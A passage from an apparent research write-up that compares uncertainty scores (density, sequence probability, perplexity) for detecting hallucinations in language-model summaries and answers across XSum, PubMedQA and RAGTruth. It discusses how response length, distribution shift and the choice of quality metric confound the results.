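Sequence probability seems to fail for different reasons on the two datasets. On PubMedQA, Gemma's PRR by ROUGE-L is −0.526 with sequence probability and 0.557 with perplexity, which removes most of the effect of length. Long answers probably had low sequence probabilities but overlapped more with the reference answers. On this dataset, distance performs only as well as perplexity, a simple confidence score.

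On XSum, perplexity fails as badly as sequence probability, so length doesn't explain the failure. Both models were more confident in the summaries that were less similar to the references. Copying might be the cause, because a model can be very confident in a sentence it copies from the article, while XSum's references are mostly newly written. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) contrasts them with CNN/Daily Mail's references, which often repeat sentences from the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, perplexity's PRR by ROUGE-L was slightly positive for both models, which fits this explanation. It is still a conjecture, because none of these studies measured how much the confident summaries had copied.

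Whatever the cause, a model's confidence can still be informative on BBC articles. Perplexity had a tau of 0.256 with human ratings of BBC summaries written by a model that had learned XSum's style in training, the best result of any density or perplexity score on that dataset. Perplexity is weak when a general-purpose model writes the summaries and they are scored by their similarity to a reference.

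It is also unclear what the distance score learned from XSum. Its reference set contained only responses with an AlignScore above 0.3, and few XSum summaries may have passed if those by Llama and Gemma scored as low as the benchmark's. The distance score's PRR on XSum was about twice as high by ROUGE-L as by AlignScore, so it may have learned to recognize the style of a BBC introduction more than agreement in content. SAPLMA, the classifier trained directly on embeddings, did somewhat worse than distance on XSum by AlignScore (0.129 and 0.194) but better on the other two summarization datasets.

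### Responses that people checked against the source

RAGTruth avoids flawed references because its annotators marked every passage in a response that the supplied document contradicted or didn't support. Agnimo and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it contained at least one such passage. They used the annotated responses instead of generating new ones, and ran each response back through the model that had written it to recover the probabilities and embeddings.

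The results don't support the idea that density scores suit summaries. MD and RMD were each among the five worst methods on RAGTruth for at least one of the three models. Sequence probability was among the best methods for Mistral 7B, but near or below chance for both Llama 2 models once Agnimo and colleagues compared responses of similar length. Its poor results on the Llama 2 models don't make density scores a good choice for summaries.

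RAGTruth, however, contains summaries, answers to questions about a passage, and texts written from structured data, and the main comparison pools all three. A score could do well by separating the type with the most hallucinations from the other two.

Counting a whole response as hallucinated if any part is unsupported also makes longer responses more likely to be counted. If every sentence had a 10 percent chance of containing something unsupported, independently of the others, 27 percent of three-sentence responses would count as hallucinated and 85 percent of eighteen-sentence ones. Agnimo and colleagues found these rates in the shortest and longest fifths of Llama 2 13B's responses, although they didn't count sentences. Within each fifth, token count predicted hallucination with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. Length could explain much of the apparent difference between summaries and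 short answers, since a 194-token response, the average in RAGTruth, has many more chances to be wrong than a four-token answer.

### Explanations that the data can't yet separate

The features that might explain the difference still occur together in most tests.

| Test | Information needed | Datasets | Basis for quality | Typical reference output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC summarizer | In the prompt | Four merged, one familiar | General rating by people | One or more sentences |
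| XSum | In the prompt | One | Comparison with one reference | 30 tokens |
| CoQA | In the prompt | One | Match with a known answer | 4 tokens |
| TriviaQA | In the weights | One | Match with a known answer | 4 tokens |
| GSM8k | Numbers in the prompt, method in the weights | One | Correct final answer | 129 tokens |

The effect of shift is the best established, because the BBC experiment compared results with and without shift using the same model and raters. Output RMD had a tau of 0.314 within SAMSum alone, so a shift can help even without mixing datasets, perhaps because a summarizer's failures are more obvious on unfamiliar text.

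Length is harder to separate from the basis for judging quality, because a long text can't simply be matched against an answer key. Researchers instead compare it with a reference, ask people to rate it or check its claims one by one. An experimenter could isolate length by asking the same trivia questions twice, once for a bare name and once for a paragraph, and grading only the name in both. To isolate the basis for judging quality, the experimenter could grade the same summaries separately for truth, faithfulness and general quality. If density predicted only general quality, its success in summarization would have little to do with factual error.

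The role of the source needs a similar test, with the same questions asked with and without a passage that contains the answer. CoQA shows that a passage alone isn't sufficient, but a passage might still help when the answers are long.

How well the competing score performs can't be varied independently, because it depends on the other features. Sequence probability performed worse on the same translations when the metric changed from COMET to AlignScore, and long answers made it perform worse on PubMedQA. A density score's margin over the competing score can therefore grow even when the density score itself barely improves. On Stable LM's translations from German, RMD's PRR rose by only 0.02, but its gap behind sequence probability shrank from 0.42 to 0.01.
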